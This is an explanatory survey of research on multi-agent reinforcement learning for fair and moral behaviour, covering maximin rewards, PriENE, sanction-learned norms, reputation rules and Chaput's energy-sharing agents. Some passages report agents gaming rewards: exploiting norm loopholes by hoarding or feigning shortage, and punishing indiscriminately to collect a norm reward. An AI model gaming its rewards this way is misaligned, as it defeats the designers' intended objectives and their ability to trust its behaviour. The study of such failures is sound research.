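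Maximin also gives no guidance when two agents are equally badly off. If B and C are both at 4 and A feeds one of them, the minimum stays at 4 and A receives no positive sanction. A receives the 0.4 only after the second throw, when both have been fed and the minimum rises. When two societies are equally good for the worst-off person, Rawls compares the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. Harsanyi describes this rule in a footnote, but RAWL·E does not include it.

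A softer version of maximin gives every agent some weight, with the most for the worst-off. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such measure, the generalized Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and multiplies them by decreasing weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, well-being of 4, 4 and 14 scores

0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5.0

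If A feeds one of the two hungry agents, the figures become 4, 7 and 11 and the score rises to 5.6, so the help counts. In the earlier choice, raising C by 1 scores 7.1 and raising A and B by 10 each scores 10.5, so this measure favors the large gain. Other weights could reverse that result. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a single setting, α, to adjust the priority of the worst-off, and its objective becomes pure maximin as α grows without limit. With either method, a designer has to decide how much priority the worst-off deserve.

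### Combining four principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri tried a different remedy, which was to have each agent follow several principles at once. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, call the method PriENE. Its agents are again deep Q-learners, and their ordinary reward represents egoism, the pursuit of one's own good. Three other principles each produce a sanction that depends on whether an action improved or worsened a particular quantity:

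- Utilitarianism uses the sum of everyone's well-being.
- Maximin uses the lowest well-being.
- Egalitarianism uses the total distance of all agents from the average, which should be as small as possible.

The agent averages the sanctions and adds the result to its reward. Suppose each sanction is +1, 0 or −1, and A throws a berry to C as before. The sum stays at 27, for a sanction of 0. The minimum rises from 4 to 7 and the total distance from the average falls from 10 to 4, for a sanction of +1 each. The average sanction is 0.67.

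Now suppose that A, which is already well fed, picks a berry for itself and rises from 14 to 17. The sum increases, the minimum stays the same, and the total distance from the average grows from 10 to 14. The principles conflict over this ordinary act, and their sanctions of +1, 0 and −1 average to 0, so A learns nothing from them about whether picking the berry was right.

Woodgate and Ajmeri mention two other ways to combine the sanctions. An agent could treat an action as wrong if it violates any principle, which would penalize A for picking the berry. Or it could follow the most common verdict, but here all three verdicts differ.

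They also used a third harvest to compare PriENE with groups that followed a single principle. In this harvest, each agent can collect berries of only one color, and some colors are more plentiful than others. The table shows averages over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Group | Total berries | Most berries | Fewest berries | Length of episode | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 69.12 | 35.48 | 2.06 | 95.08 | 0.43 |
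| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 42.90 | 1.96 | 100.55 | 0.48 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 37.95 | 2.09 | 106.20 | 0.42 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 29.28 | 3.23 | 94.83 | 0.38 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 35.00 | 2.81 | 106.85 | 0.37 |

PriENE had the lowest inequality and the longest episodes, and came second on the total and on the poorest agent's share. It also did better than each single principle on the measure that principle was meant to improve. Some margins are tiny, such as a Gini coefficient of 0.37 against 0.38 for the egalitarians. Woodgate and Ajmeri present the results as preliminary and report no significance tests.

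The maximin group's result is more surprising. It collected the most berries in total, but its poorest agent had only 2.09, barely above the egoist group's 2.06. This fits the earlier finding that RAWL·E did not significantly raise the number of berries the hungriest agent ate. Egalitarian agents did much more for the poorest but collected the fewest berries in total. They may have helped the poorest more because the egalitarian sanction responds to many more actions. It can reward help for any agent below the average, while the maximin sanction rewards help only when it raises the lowest figure.

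Woodgate and Ajmeri give conflicts between principles as a reason for combining them, but they did not measure how often the sanctions disagreed or what the agents did when that happened, so the good averages could come from situations in which the principles agree. Giving each principle equal weight is also a moral decision. Woodgate (2025) acknowledges in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that reasonable people disagree about morality, and that building one doctrine into a system may impose it on those who reject it. Every PriENE agent used the same principles and the same average, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a utilitarian agent shared a harvest with an egalitarian one.

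## Norms learned from public punishment

The RAWL·E agents recorded their habits as norms, but their motive to help came from a reward the researchers had written. Many human rules develop without anyone designing them, as people notice what others get criticized for, begin to avoid it, and criticize it themselves. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn rules in a similar way. These agents sanction one another, rather than themselves as in RAWL·E, and the whole group learns of each sanction.

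### How agents learn what the group punishes

Each agent can fire a beam at others nearby. Whenever another agent is in range, firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. All agents receive a running list of these decisions from across the map, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired.

Each agent uses the list to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes the potential punisher's view just before the decision and predicts whether the group would punish. A separate network chooses the agent's actions and learns from

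total reward = game reward + norm reward

The norm reward is +α if the agent fires when its classifier predicts punishment, −β if it fires when the classifier predicts none, and 0 if it does not fire. In the first of two games, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4. For the agents, an act is wrong if it looks like acts the group has punished, and they have no separate list of forbidden acts.

A small chance difference in who gets punished can start a norm, because the classifier's training gives punished and unpunished cases the same total weight, although punishments are much rarer. Suppose untrained agents fire at random and hit gray agents in 60 of 1,000 opportunities and red agents in 40 of 1,000. Gray agents then make up 60% of the punished cases but only 49% of the unpunished ones. The classifier's output for a gray agent tends towards 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.49) = 0.55, just above the threshold of 0.5,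 and its output for a red agent tends towards 0.44. Firing at a gray agent now brings a reward of 0.2 and firing at a red one brings a penalty of 0.4, so the agents hit gray ones more often and the difference grows. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

### Two games with several workable rules

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a map with 384 sites for red, green or blue berries. Each color grows faster the more sites it has. Agents can replant a site in another color, but this takes time and earns no reward. An agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its preferred color and 1 for any other, and half of the agents prefer red while the other half prefer green.

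About 0.12 berries grow per step across the map when the three colors have equal shares of the sites, compared with 0.37 when one color has every site. The group therefore gains by settling on one color, but its members disagree about which, and each would rather eat while others plant. Agents take on the color of the berry they last planted and may turn gray after eating, so a gray agent is probably leaving the planting to others. A first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the agent for 25 steps.

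The other game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind, so they have to agree on which kind to clean and who cleans it.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, comparing their agents with ordinary actor-critic learners that had the same beam but no norm reward. In the berry game, the leading color came to cover more than half of the sites on average, and the group earned more than the ordinary learners, even after losses from punishment. The agents also earned more in the cleaning game, where they concentrated on one kind of pollution. They hit each other about as often as the ordinary learners did in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from whom they hit rather than from less punishment.

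The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When the classifiers kept learning in the cleaning game, the group's return rose steeply and then fell back. One possible reason is that once free riding becomes rare, the classifiers get no new examples of its punishment and forget what they learned, so the behavior can return.

In another test, each agent learned only from sanctions it had observed itself. These groups still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as groups with the public list. With the public list, agents keep their rewards and policies private, but each entry includes what the potential punisher saw, so they still share observations, as the self-referencing agents did.

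### Joining a group that already has a norm

Public punishment helps only agents that can learn from what happens to others. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by placing a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or other shared space. The members already followed an arbitrary norm, such as leaving by a particular door, and a red cross appeared on anyone who broke it. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm, and then had to complete two tasks without breaking it.

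Deep Q-learners trained for a million steps on each norm and succeeded in 8.0% or 12.7% of tests, depending on the type of network. The best language model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm, not following it. The best human attempts at 25 of the 50 norms reached 88%.

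The language models learned mostly from their own punishments. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. In that time, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this supposed rule, and none was punished. The classifiers of Vinitsky and colleagues use this kind of evidence because they train on both punished and unpunished cases.

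### Who pays for punishment?

Punishing a free rider takes time and effort, but the whole group benefits if the free rider starts to work. Suppose punishing lowers the punisher's reward by 2 and leads to planting worth 1 to each of 16 agents, including the punisher. Ignoring the free rider's own losses, the group gains 14 overall, but the punisher loses 1. Every agent would therefore rather leave punishment to someone else, and if they all do, nobody punishes free riders. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

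The group could also punish agents that fail to punish, but then someone has to punish those who don't do that, and so on without end. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe this regress and some ways to stop it, such as a central fund for fines, a payment for justified punishment, or a better reputation for those who punish.

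Vinitsky and colleagues avoid the problem by building a motive to enforce norms into each agent's reward, while the group's own history determines what those norms forbid. All their agents had this motive, so the experiments did not test what happens if an owner leaves it out. An agent without it could benefit from the order that the others maintain without helping to enforce it.

A reward for punishing can also distract agents from their task. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method in the Coin Game and credits that method to a different 2022 paper. In the game, two agents earn 1 for each coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses 2. Both agents ended up punishing every action to collect the norm reward, and neither learned to pick up coins.

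Tang and colleagues' own agents get no reward for punishing. Each agent first learns which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward, then fines those actions in proportion to their severity. It does so less often if the fines have no effect. The researchers analyze a game in which five agents can each put 1 into a pot that is tripled and divided equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents would fine it δ for contributing nothing, contributing gives it a higher reward when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In the experiments, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation even when the punisher lost 1.4 by imposing it. A fine of 0.2 did so only when the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

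The method also earned the highest returns in four grid games, but these results do not show that self-interested agents would choose to punish. A fixed formula determines when agents issue fines, so an agent cannot learn to avoid losing reward by leaving punishment to others.

Dasgupta and Musolesi let agents choose whether to punish. Groups of five deep Q-learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each agent used a separate network for punishment decisions. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 back, for a net loss of 3, which it could recover only if a better reputation attracted good partners. In another, it got 12 back, for a net gain of 2. Punishing one's own partner promoted cooperation, and more so when agents could also choose partners by reputation. Punishment by outsiders led to more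 cooperation than punishment by partners, but groups that punished only their own partners earned the most in total, so selecting a group by cooperation alone would have meant a lower total reward.

### How a pointless rule helped

Agents also have to learn how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using rules they wrote themselves. Twelve agents, each with its own network, took turns playing in groups of eight. Berries were plentiful and worth 4 points each, but one color was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, each further berry earned it only 1 point. By then it had eaten many other berries, which made the cause hard to identify.

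Some populations had no rules, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some had taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent broke a taboo, the others saw it change color. Agents could hit each other with a beam, which lost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, but the group still lost 20 points in total.

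Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They learned to avoid it under the useful taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the poisoning, and the group earned more even after subtracting what it lost through enforcement. The populations with the additional, pointless taboo did even better in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

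Köster and colleagues think the second taboo helps by giving agents more practice at punishing. Agents commit more violations early on when there are two taboos, so they get more chances to learn how to spot and hit a violator. That skill works for any taboo, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. Köster and colleagues tested this explanation by placing single agents in an empty room with either one berry or one violator. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to punish the violator and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Late in training, these populations also ate fewer forbidden berries overall, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

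This is good evidence that practice in enforcing rules matters, but the experiment made the skill easy to transfer. Breaking either taboo caused the same change of color, so agents could practice for one rule by enforcing the other. As Dasgupta and Musolesi point out, the game also contains no social dilemma, because avoiding poison is in each agent's own interest. It remains open whether a pointless rule would help agents enforce a rule that requires sacrifice.

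### Norms that are stable but bad

Enforcement can keep a rule in place whatever its content. Suppose the agents in the orchard start punishing, for no reason, any agent that eats from the northern trees. Each agent that obeys gives up one apple a day. An agent that disobeys gains an apple but has a 50% chance of a penalty of 4, so it loses 1 on average. Agents that punish it earn a norm reward. Everyone would have more apples without the rule, yet no agent gains by breaking it alone or by refusing to enforce it. Köster and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Boyd and Richerson whose title summarizes this idea, "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups".

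Some arbitrary rules are harmless or useful. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, gives the example of traffic lights, which help drivers because everyone responds to the same signals, even though red could just as well mean go. The choice of berry color in Allelopathic Harvest, however, affects how much everyone gets. Several of the groups moved towards blue, the color that nobody preferred. If all agents eat equally often, an entirely blue map yields about 0.37 points per step, an entirely red or green one 0.55, and an even mixture 0.16. The blue norm is much better than no agreement, but a third worse than either alternative. An agent that tries to replant the map in red risks punishment.

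Norms could also become discriminatory. In these games, an agent's color shows what it has recently done, but the classifier would learn from any visible difference. If color instead showed which company owned an agent, and random early hits fell slightly more often on one company's agents, the group could learn to punish those agents as a rule. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method might select harmful or deeply unfair norms in some games. Freezing the classifiers makes such a norm harder to reform, because agents keep earning rewards for punishing whatever the group disapproved of early in training.

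People could try to influence which norms machines learn by sanctioning them too. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that human drivers could honk at self-driving cars, which would learn from the honking as they do from each other's sanctions. The researchers did not test this, and a few people might have little effect on a large group of machines that have already begun to enforce another rule.

### Reputation as enforcement

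Agents can also enforce a norm by refusing to cooperate with those who have broken it. Punishing this way can require no sacrifice, because an agent that defects on a wrongdoer keeps what it would have given up by cooperating. The method depends on reputations, from which agents learn how strangers have behaved.

*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) describes experiments in which 500 Q-learners play single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Each agent has a good or bad reputation and sees its own and its partner's before choosing a move. A central rule then updates the agent's reputation based on its move and its partner's reputation. The table shows the reputation an agent gets under four such rules.

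| Rule | Cooperates with good partner | Defects on good partner | Cooperates with bad partner | Defects on bad partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Image Score simply rewards cooperation, so an agent that defects on a wrongdoer damages its own reputation. Agents therefore have no incentive to treat wrongdoers differently, and a good reputation loses its value. Both successful rules distinguish justified from unjustified defection.

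Even with a good rule, cooperation needs enough agents that take reputations into account. With the earlier payoffs, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Let x be the share of agents that cooperate only with partners in good standing, and suppose all the others defect. Having a good reputation instead of a bad one then adds 3x to an agent's expected payoff in the next round, which is worth 2.7x now with a discount factor of 0.9. Cooperating with a good partner is therefore worthwhile only if x is above about 0.37. Chiva Gil found such a tipping point in the experiments, where the population moved quickly to cooperation once enough agents responded to reputations. Stern Judging required fewer of these agents than Simple Standing.

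The learning algorithm also affected whether populations reached that point. Noisy updates helped, as did learning rates that depended on how often an agent had tried an action. These choices may explain why earlier results were worse. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Q-learners with public reputations learned to cooperate only if the researchers added an extra reward or agents with fixed strategies.

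In Chiva Gil's experiments, every agent sees its partner's reputation perfectly. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) instead uses a model in which an agent sees the reputation only with probability q and otherwise treats its partner as good. In the calculation above, the benefit of a good reputation then falls to 2.7 × q. Even if every agent takes reputations into account, an agent gains by cooperating only if q is above 0.37.

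A reputation system doesn't change the agents' rewards, so it could work with machines from different owners. But it centralizes moral judgment, because whoever writes the assessment rule decides what counts as justified. Chiva Gil plans to replace the central scores with gossip, which may be mistaken or dishonest. An agent could then ruin a rival's reputation with a false report, and under Stern Judging, anyone who kept cooperating with that rival would get a bad reputation too.

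## Energy-sharing agents with conflicting moral values

A reputation rule such as Stern Judging assigns each move a single rating, but many decisions involve several values, and the same move can be good by one and bad by another. When electricity is scarce, heating a home keeps its residents comfortable but may leave less for the neighbors or require a more polluting supply. If no available action satisfies every value, somebody has to decide which ones to prioritize.

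The computer scientist Rémy Chaput and several colleagues in France have used a simulated neighborhood to study energy-sharing agents with conflicting moral values. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) presented two learning algorithms for these agents, QSOM and QDSOM. Related work added judges that weigh arguments about each value and a way to ask users what to do when values conflict.

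### A neighborhood short of energy

Each building has its own agent. The smaller neighborhood has 20 households, five offices and a school, and the larger one has 80 households, 19 offices and a school. A local hydroelectric plant supplies all the buildings. Each building also produces a little energy, for example from solar panels, and stores it in a battery. Agents can trade with the national grid, which uses more polluting sources. The buildings' hourly needs come from real U.S. consumption data. Energy is scarce most of the time, so the group over-consumes if every agent tries to meet its building's needs in full.

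Each agent observes 11 numbers. Eight, such as the hour and the amount of energy available, are the same for all agents, and three, such as the charge of its battery, are private. Its action consists of six numbers that set, for example, how much energy it consumes, stores, buys and sells.

The researchers wrote separate rewards for comfort, for limiting over-consumption and for equity. The equity reward uses the Hoover index, which is the share of total comfort that would have to move from better-off to worse-off buildings to make all of them equally comfortable. Equality is 1 minus this index, and an agent's equity reward is the equality of the whole group minus the equality of the group without that agent.

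Suppose three buildings have comfort levels of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Making them equal would mean moving 0.4 of the total of 1.8, so equality is 1 − 0.4 / 1.8 = 0.78. Without one of the comfortable buildings, equality would be 0.70, so that building's agent gets a reward of 0.08. Without the third building, equality would be 1, so the third agent gets −0.22. The agent whose building is short of energy gets the penalty, even if neighboring buildings caused the shortage. A comfortable building's agent could raise its reward only from 0.08 to 0.10 by cutting the building's comfort to 0.5, the average of the other two.

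### How QSOM and QDSOM learn

Ordinary Q-learning needs a table with a column for every action. If an agent chose just two amounts of energy between 0 and 1,000 watt-hours, in steps of one, it would have about a million actions. QSOM shrinks the table with two self-organizing maps, which are grids of typical examples. When a new data point arrives, the closest example moves towards it, and that example's neighbors on the grid move a little too. After many data points, the examples spread over the situations that occur in practice.

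With the settings that worked best, an agent's first map held 144 typical situations and its second held nine typical actions. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the typical situation closest to its 11 observations. The corresponding row of the table has a Q-value for each of the nine typical actions.
2. It picks one of these actions at random, with a higher probability for higher Q-values.
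3. It makes small random changes to the action's six numbers and carries out the result.
4. It adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. If the sum is higher than the chosen action's Q-value, the changed action did better than expected, and the agent moves the typical action towards it.
5. It updates the Q-value as in ordinary Q-learning and, to a lesser degree, the Q-values of similar situations and actions.
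6. It moves the typical situation, and its neighbors on the map, towards what it observed.

Suppose a typical action consumes 0.50 of the maximum and has a Q-value of 5, and the agent tries 0.60 instead. It earns a reward of 0.9, and the best action in the next situation is worth 5.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward plus the discounted future value is 0.9 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.58, which is more than 5. With the researchers' learning rates of 0.2 for actions and 0.6 for Q-values, the typical action moves to 0.52 and its Q-value rises to 5.35.

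Most learning algorithms gradually reduce their learning rates and random exploration so that behavior settles. Chaput and colleagues kept both constant so that agents could adapt if the ethical rewards changed. As a result, the agents never stop experimenting. QDSOM differs from QSOM only in its maps, whose examples move far in response to an unfamiliar data point and barely move in response to a familiar one.

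Neither algorithm is deep reinforcement learning. A self-organizing map counts as a neural network, but it has only one layer of stored examples, and the agent's decisions come from a table of 144 × 9 = 1,296 Q-values. People can read and compare these values directly, which is difficult with a deep network.

### Comparison with deep learning

The researchers compared their algorithms with two deep reinforcement learning algorithms: DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and MADDPG, which adds a central critic during training. Some tests rewarded both restraint, meaning low over-consumption, and comfort, combined either as a weighted sum (0.8 × restraint + 0.2 × comfort) or as a product. In two other tests, the reward began as restraint alone and became the average of restraint and equity after 2,000 steps. In the harder of these, the average also included comfort after 6,000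 steps.

The table shows the average score per step over ten runs in the smaller neighborhood, with the same daily pattern of needs all year.

| Reward | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Restraint | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Weighted sum | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Product | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| One change | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
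| Two changes | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

QSOM did significantly better than DDPG in 20 of 24 comparisons and better than MADDPG in all 24. The comparisons covered both neighborhood sizes, with and without seasonal differences in needs. QDSOM, which uses more flexible maps, did no better than QSOM, even when the reward changed.

Comparing rows of the table gives the best evidence of adaptation. DDPG did about as well as QSOM on equity and restraint separately. If it had handled the switch between them smoothly, it should have scored above 0.87, but it scored 0.79, while QSOM scored 0.90. However, each change added a value and kept the old ones, so the agents never had to unlearn something that had become wrong. The scores also cover the whole run, including the time before the change, so they don't measure how fast the agents recovered.

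MADDPG's low scores are weak evidence against central training. Its score of 0.56 on equity, where even DDPG reached 0.99, suggests that its training failed for some more basic reason. Chaput and colleagues have a better argument for leaving MADDPG out, which is that its agents stop learning once they are in use and would have to go on sharing private data to keep adapting. The researchers tested the algorithms only in this simulation and concede that QSOM's success might not carry over to tasks with far more inputs, such as learning from images.

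### Judges that weigh arguments

A formula such as 0.8 × restraint + 0.2 × comfort does little to help a resident understand why an agent got its reward. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (2021) therefore introduced separate judging agents that apply logical rules, and *AJAR* (2023) describes judges that use arguments. Chaput's thesis covers both kinds in the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*. Each of the four judges covers one moral value: security of supply (meeting the building's needs), affordability, inclusiveness (equal comfort) or environmental sustainability.

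Each argument-based judge has a list of arguments for and against calling an action moral, and a record of which arguments attack which others. After a learning agent acts, the judge discards the arguments that are false in the current situation. It then removes any argument that another successfully attacks. An attack fails if a further argument defeats the attacker.

For example, the argument "this building did not consume too much" counts in the agent's favor, and "it consumed more than average" attacks it. If the building has been short of energy for several steps, that fact defeats the attack, and the favorable argument stands. The judge then turns the surviving arguments into a number. The simplest method is to divide the number of favorable arguments by the total number of favorable and unfavorable ones, so three for and one against gives 0.75.

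Each judge reasons separately, so an argument about the environment cannot attack one about affordability. This lets designers add or remove a value without revising the rest, but it also means that no argument covers what to do when values conflict. A formula resolves those conflicts afterwards by combining the four numbers into one reward.

Arguments can help designers find and close loopholes. An agent might hoard energy in one step to earn a reward for generosity in the next. A designer who sees this pattern in the record can add an argument about hoarding that defeats the one about generosity. Exceptions can also create loopholes. A building could deliberately run short of energy to qualify for the excuse in the example above. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) studies such gaming of norms, called "norm avoidance", and proposes a way to reduce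 it.

Yes-or-no arguments also make a coarse training signal. If an argument applies whenever a building consumes over 10% more than average, an agent that cuts the excess from 20% to 12% gets the same reward. Even so, agents in the thesis experiments scored above 0.9 with every method of counting arguments and combining judgments. QDSOM did better than QSOM in most of these tests, although QSOM had done better with the earlier rewards.

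Chaput suggested that ordinary residents may find a map of arguments easier to understand than a list of rules, but did not test this with users. *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presents a project, running through 2027, on how designers without AI expertise could use arguments to build and explain rewards.

The judges are the most centralized part of the system, and the thesis chapter describes them as "some sort of central controller." They receive data from every building because they need it to determine whether one consumed more than average. Whoever runs the judges can therefore see private data that neighbors cannot see about one another.

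### Can one number represent several values?

QSOM needs a single reward, so the four judgments have to be combined. Averaging them can hide conflicts, as it did with PriENE's sanctions, because scores of 0.5 and 0.5 on two values have the same average as 1 and 0.

A weighted sum can also rule out compromises. Suppose an agent can choose among three actions that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two values. With weights w and 1 − w, the actions are worth w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the agent pick the compromise. Multiplying the scores instead would make the agent pick it, since its product is about 0.2 and the others are 0. But a product is very low for any action that scores near 0 on one value, even if that value matters little in the situation.

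Using the lowest of the four judgments as the reward makes an agent work on its weakest value, but this can fail if that value is stuck at a low level. If sustainability cannot rise above 0.2, the reward stays at 0.2 however much the agent improves on the other three values, and the agent stops learning about them. Chaput instead picks one judgment at random, with a higher probability for lower ones, so the other values still affect learning from time to time. With three judgments of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the lowest has a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 75%.

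Ranking moral values in strict order avoids the need to weight them. In Ethicaa, an earlier system that Chaput and colleagues describe, an agent ranks its ethical principles, discards every action that is unacceptable under the top one, and moves down the list until one action remains. This works when each action is either acceptable or unacceptable under a principle. With continuous scores, exact ties are rare, so the top value alone determines almost every choice. An action that scores 0.900001 on the first value and 0 on the rest would beat one that scores 0.9 on all of them. The lexicographic PPO used for the Ethical Gathering Game reduces this problem by tolerating small losses on the top value.

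*MoralityGym* (February 2026), a set of test environments modeled on the trolley problem, ranks moral norms and measures how well an agent respects their order. Existing methods for safe reinforcement learning, which typically maximize reward within fixed limits, fell short on these tests. Each test involves only one agent, so the results can't show what happens when two agents follow different rankings.

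A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, let several theories vote on an agent's actions, with each theory's influence weighted by the designer's confidence in it. The theories have no common scale, so multiplying one theory's scores by ten would make it dominate a weighted sum even though its content had not changed. One of their methods gives each theory a limited supply of votes to use on the decisions that are most important under that theory. Another divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary.

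Suppose a designer has 70% confidence in a theory based on comfort and 30% in one based on conservation. Under the comfort theory, heating the building scores 4 points higher than saving energy, and differences between options are typically about 4. Under the conservation theory, saving energy scores 0.5 points higher, but differences are typically only 0.1. Weighting the raw differences by confidence favors heating, by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If each difference is first divided by the typical difference for its theory, heating gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and saving gets 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The agent then saves energy, because this decision is unusually important under the conservation theory. The drawback is that adding an option nobody would choose can change how much a theory's scores vary, and so change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman tested their methods on single agents in simple versions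 of the trolley problem.

A deeper difficulty is that moral judgments differ in structure. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that "good" and "bad" come in degrees and allow a neutral middle, whereas an action is simply right or wrong. Reasons for and against an action are a third category. Rewards are suited to degrees of goodness. Chaput's argument-based judges start with something like reasons but lose most of that information when they convert it to a number. An action with no arguments on either side gets 0.5, as does one with three strong arguments on each side, so a morally trivial decision can get the same score as a difficult one. Knoks and Slavkovik analyze the individual agent and do not address how agents with different standards should live together.

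### Asking the user

In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin keep the moral judgments separate. Their agent's table has four Q-values for each action, one for each moral value. When no action is good enough on all four, the agent asks its user to choose.

In the first of two training phases, five learners explore the possible actions. One gives equal weight to all four values, and each of the others gives a weight of 0.9 to a different value. The agent uses these weights only to search for useful actions, not to make later decisions. Each learner finds nine typical actions for any situation, so the finished agent has 45 to choose from.

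In the second phase, the agent stops learning new actions and begins operating. It divides each Q-value by the Q-value a perfect action would have had, because whether a score is good depends on the maximum possible. A Q-value of 6 is 86% of a maximum of 7, which is good, but 55% of a maximum of 11, which is not. The user sets a minimum percentage for each moral value and can allow alternatives, such as at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or at least 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. If at least one action meets these standards, the agent acts without asking the user. Otherwise, it treats the situation as a dilemma.

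By this definition, a dilemma can occur without a conflict of values. Suppose one action reaches 70% on every value and no other action beats it on any of them, but the user requires 75%. The agent would report a dilemma, although there is no trade-off to make. If the user set low thresholds, the agent would settle real conflicts without reporting them.

Before asking the user to choose an action, the agent removes near-duplicates and any action that is worse than another on some value and better on none. This reduced the 45 options to an average of 16 and then four. The user picks one and sets a range for each of the 11 observations, such as 10 p.m. to midnight for the hour. The agent should repeat the choice whenever the observations fall within these ranges.

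In a test of 10,000 steps, one of the researchers played the user and had to answer only 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. The thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* reports that every step counted as a dilemma, probably because the standards were too high. Each answer therefore settled about 240 situations on average, and an early one covered about 800. Broad ranges spare the user many questions, but they apply a choice to hundreds of situations the user has never considered. When Chaput tried to group similar dilemmas automatically, one method produced 1,826 groups, more than half of which contained a single case.

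The test shows that the procedure works for an expert with one agent, but not whether ordinary residents would understand the questions or agree with the choices made on their behalf. The thesis also describes artificial users for further tests, such as a "flexible ecologist" who favors the environment as long as comfort stays above a certain level, but it gives results only for Chaput's own choices.

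Another experiment raises doubts about how many of the dilemmas were real. The researchers gave 20 agents random weights for the four values and let each use the actions found in the exploration phase. The results showed clear trade-offs. For example, one agent scored about 0.8 on well-being and affordability but had the lowest equity score, about 0.4. On the environment, however, all 20 scored around 0.2. In the thesis experiments with judges, agents scored above 0.9 even when their reward was the lowest of the four judgments, which requires doing well on all four. The two experiments used different groups of agents, but the contrast suggests that the agents may have missed better actions during exploration, in which case a user would be choosing between values that did not have to conflict.

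Freezing the actions also stops QSOM from adapting, which is its main advantage. If the energy supply or the judges' standards changed, the agent would keep offering options from its old training. Chaput suggests alternating between the two phases, or letting agents keep learning while they are in use. The latter would require showing users how uncertain the estimates are. A dilemma at three in the morning would also require waking somebody up. The agent could instead take a default action and ask about similar cases the next day.

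### When neighbors rank values differently

Each user sets their own standards, so two agents in the same situation can disagree about whether it is a dilemma. *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, a talk by Chaput, gives example minimum standards of 50%, 75%, 50% and 60% for four values. If the best action reaches 60%, 70%, 80% and 65%, an agent with these standards asks its user, because the second value falls short. A neighbor's agent that requires 50% for every value takes the same action without asking.

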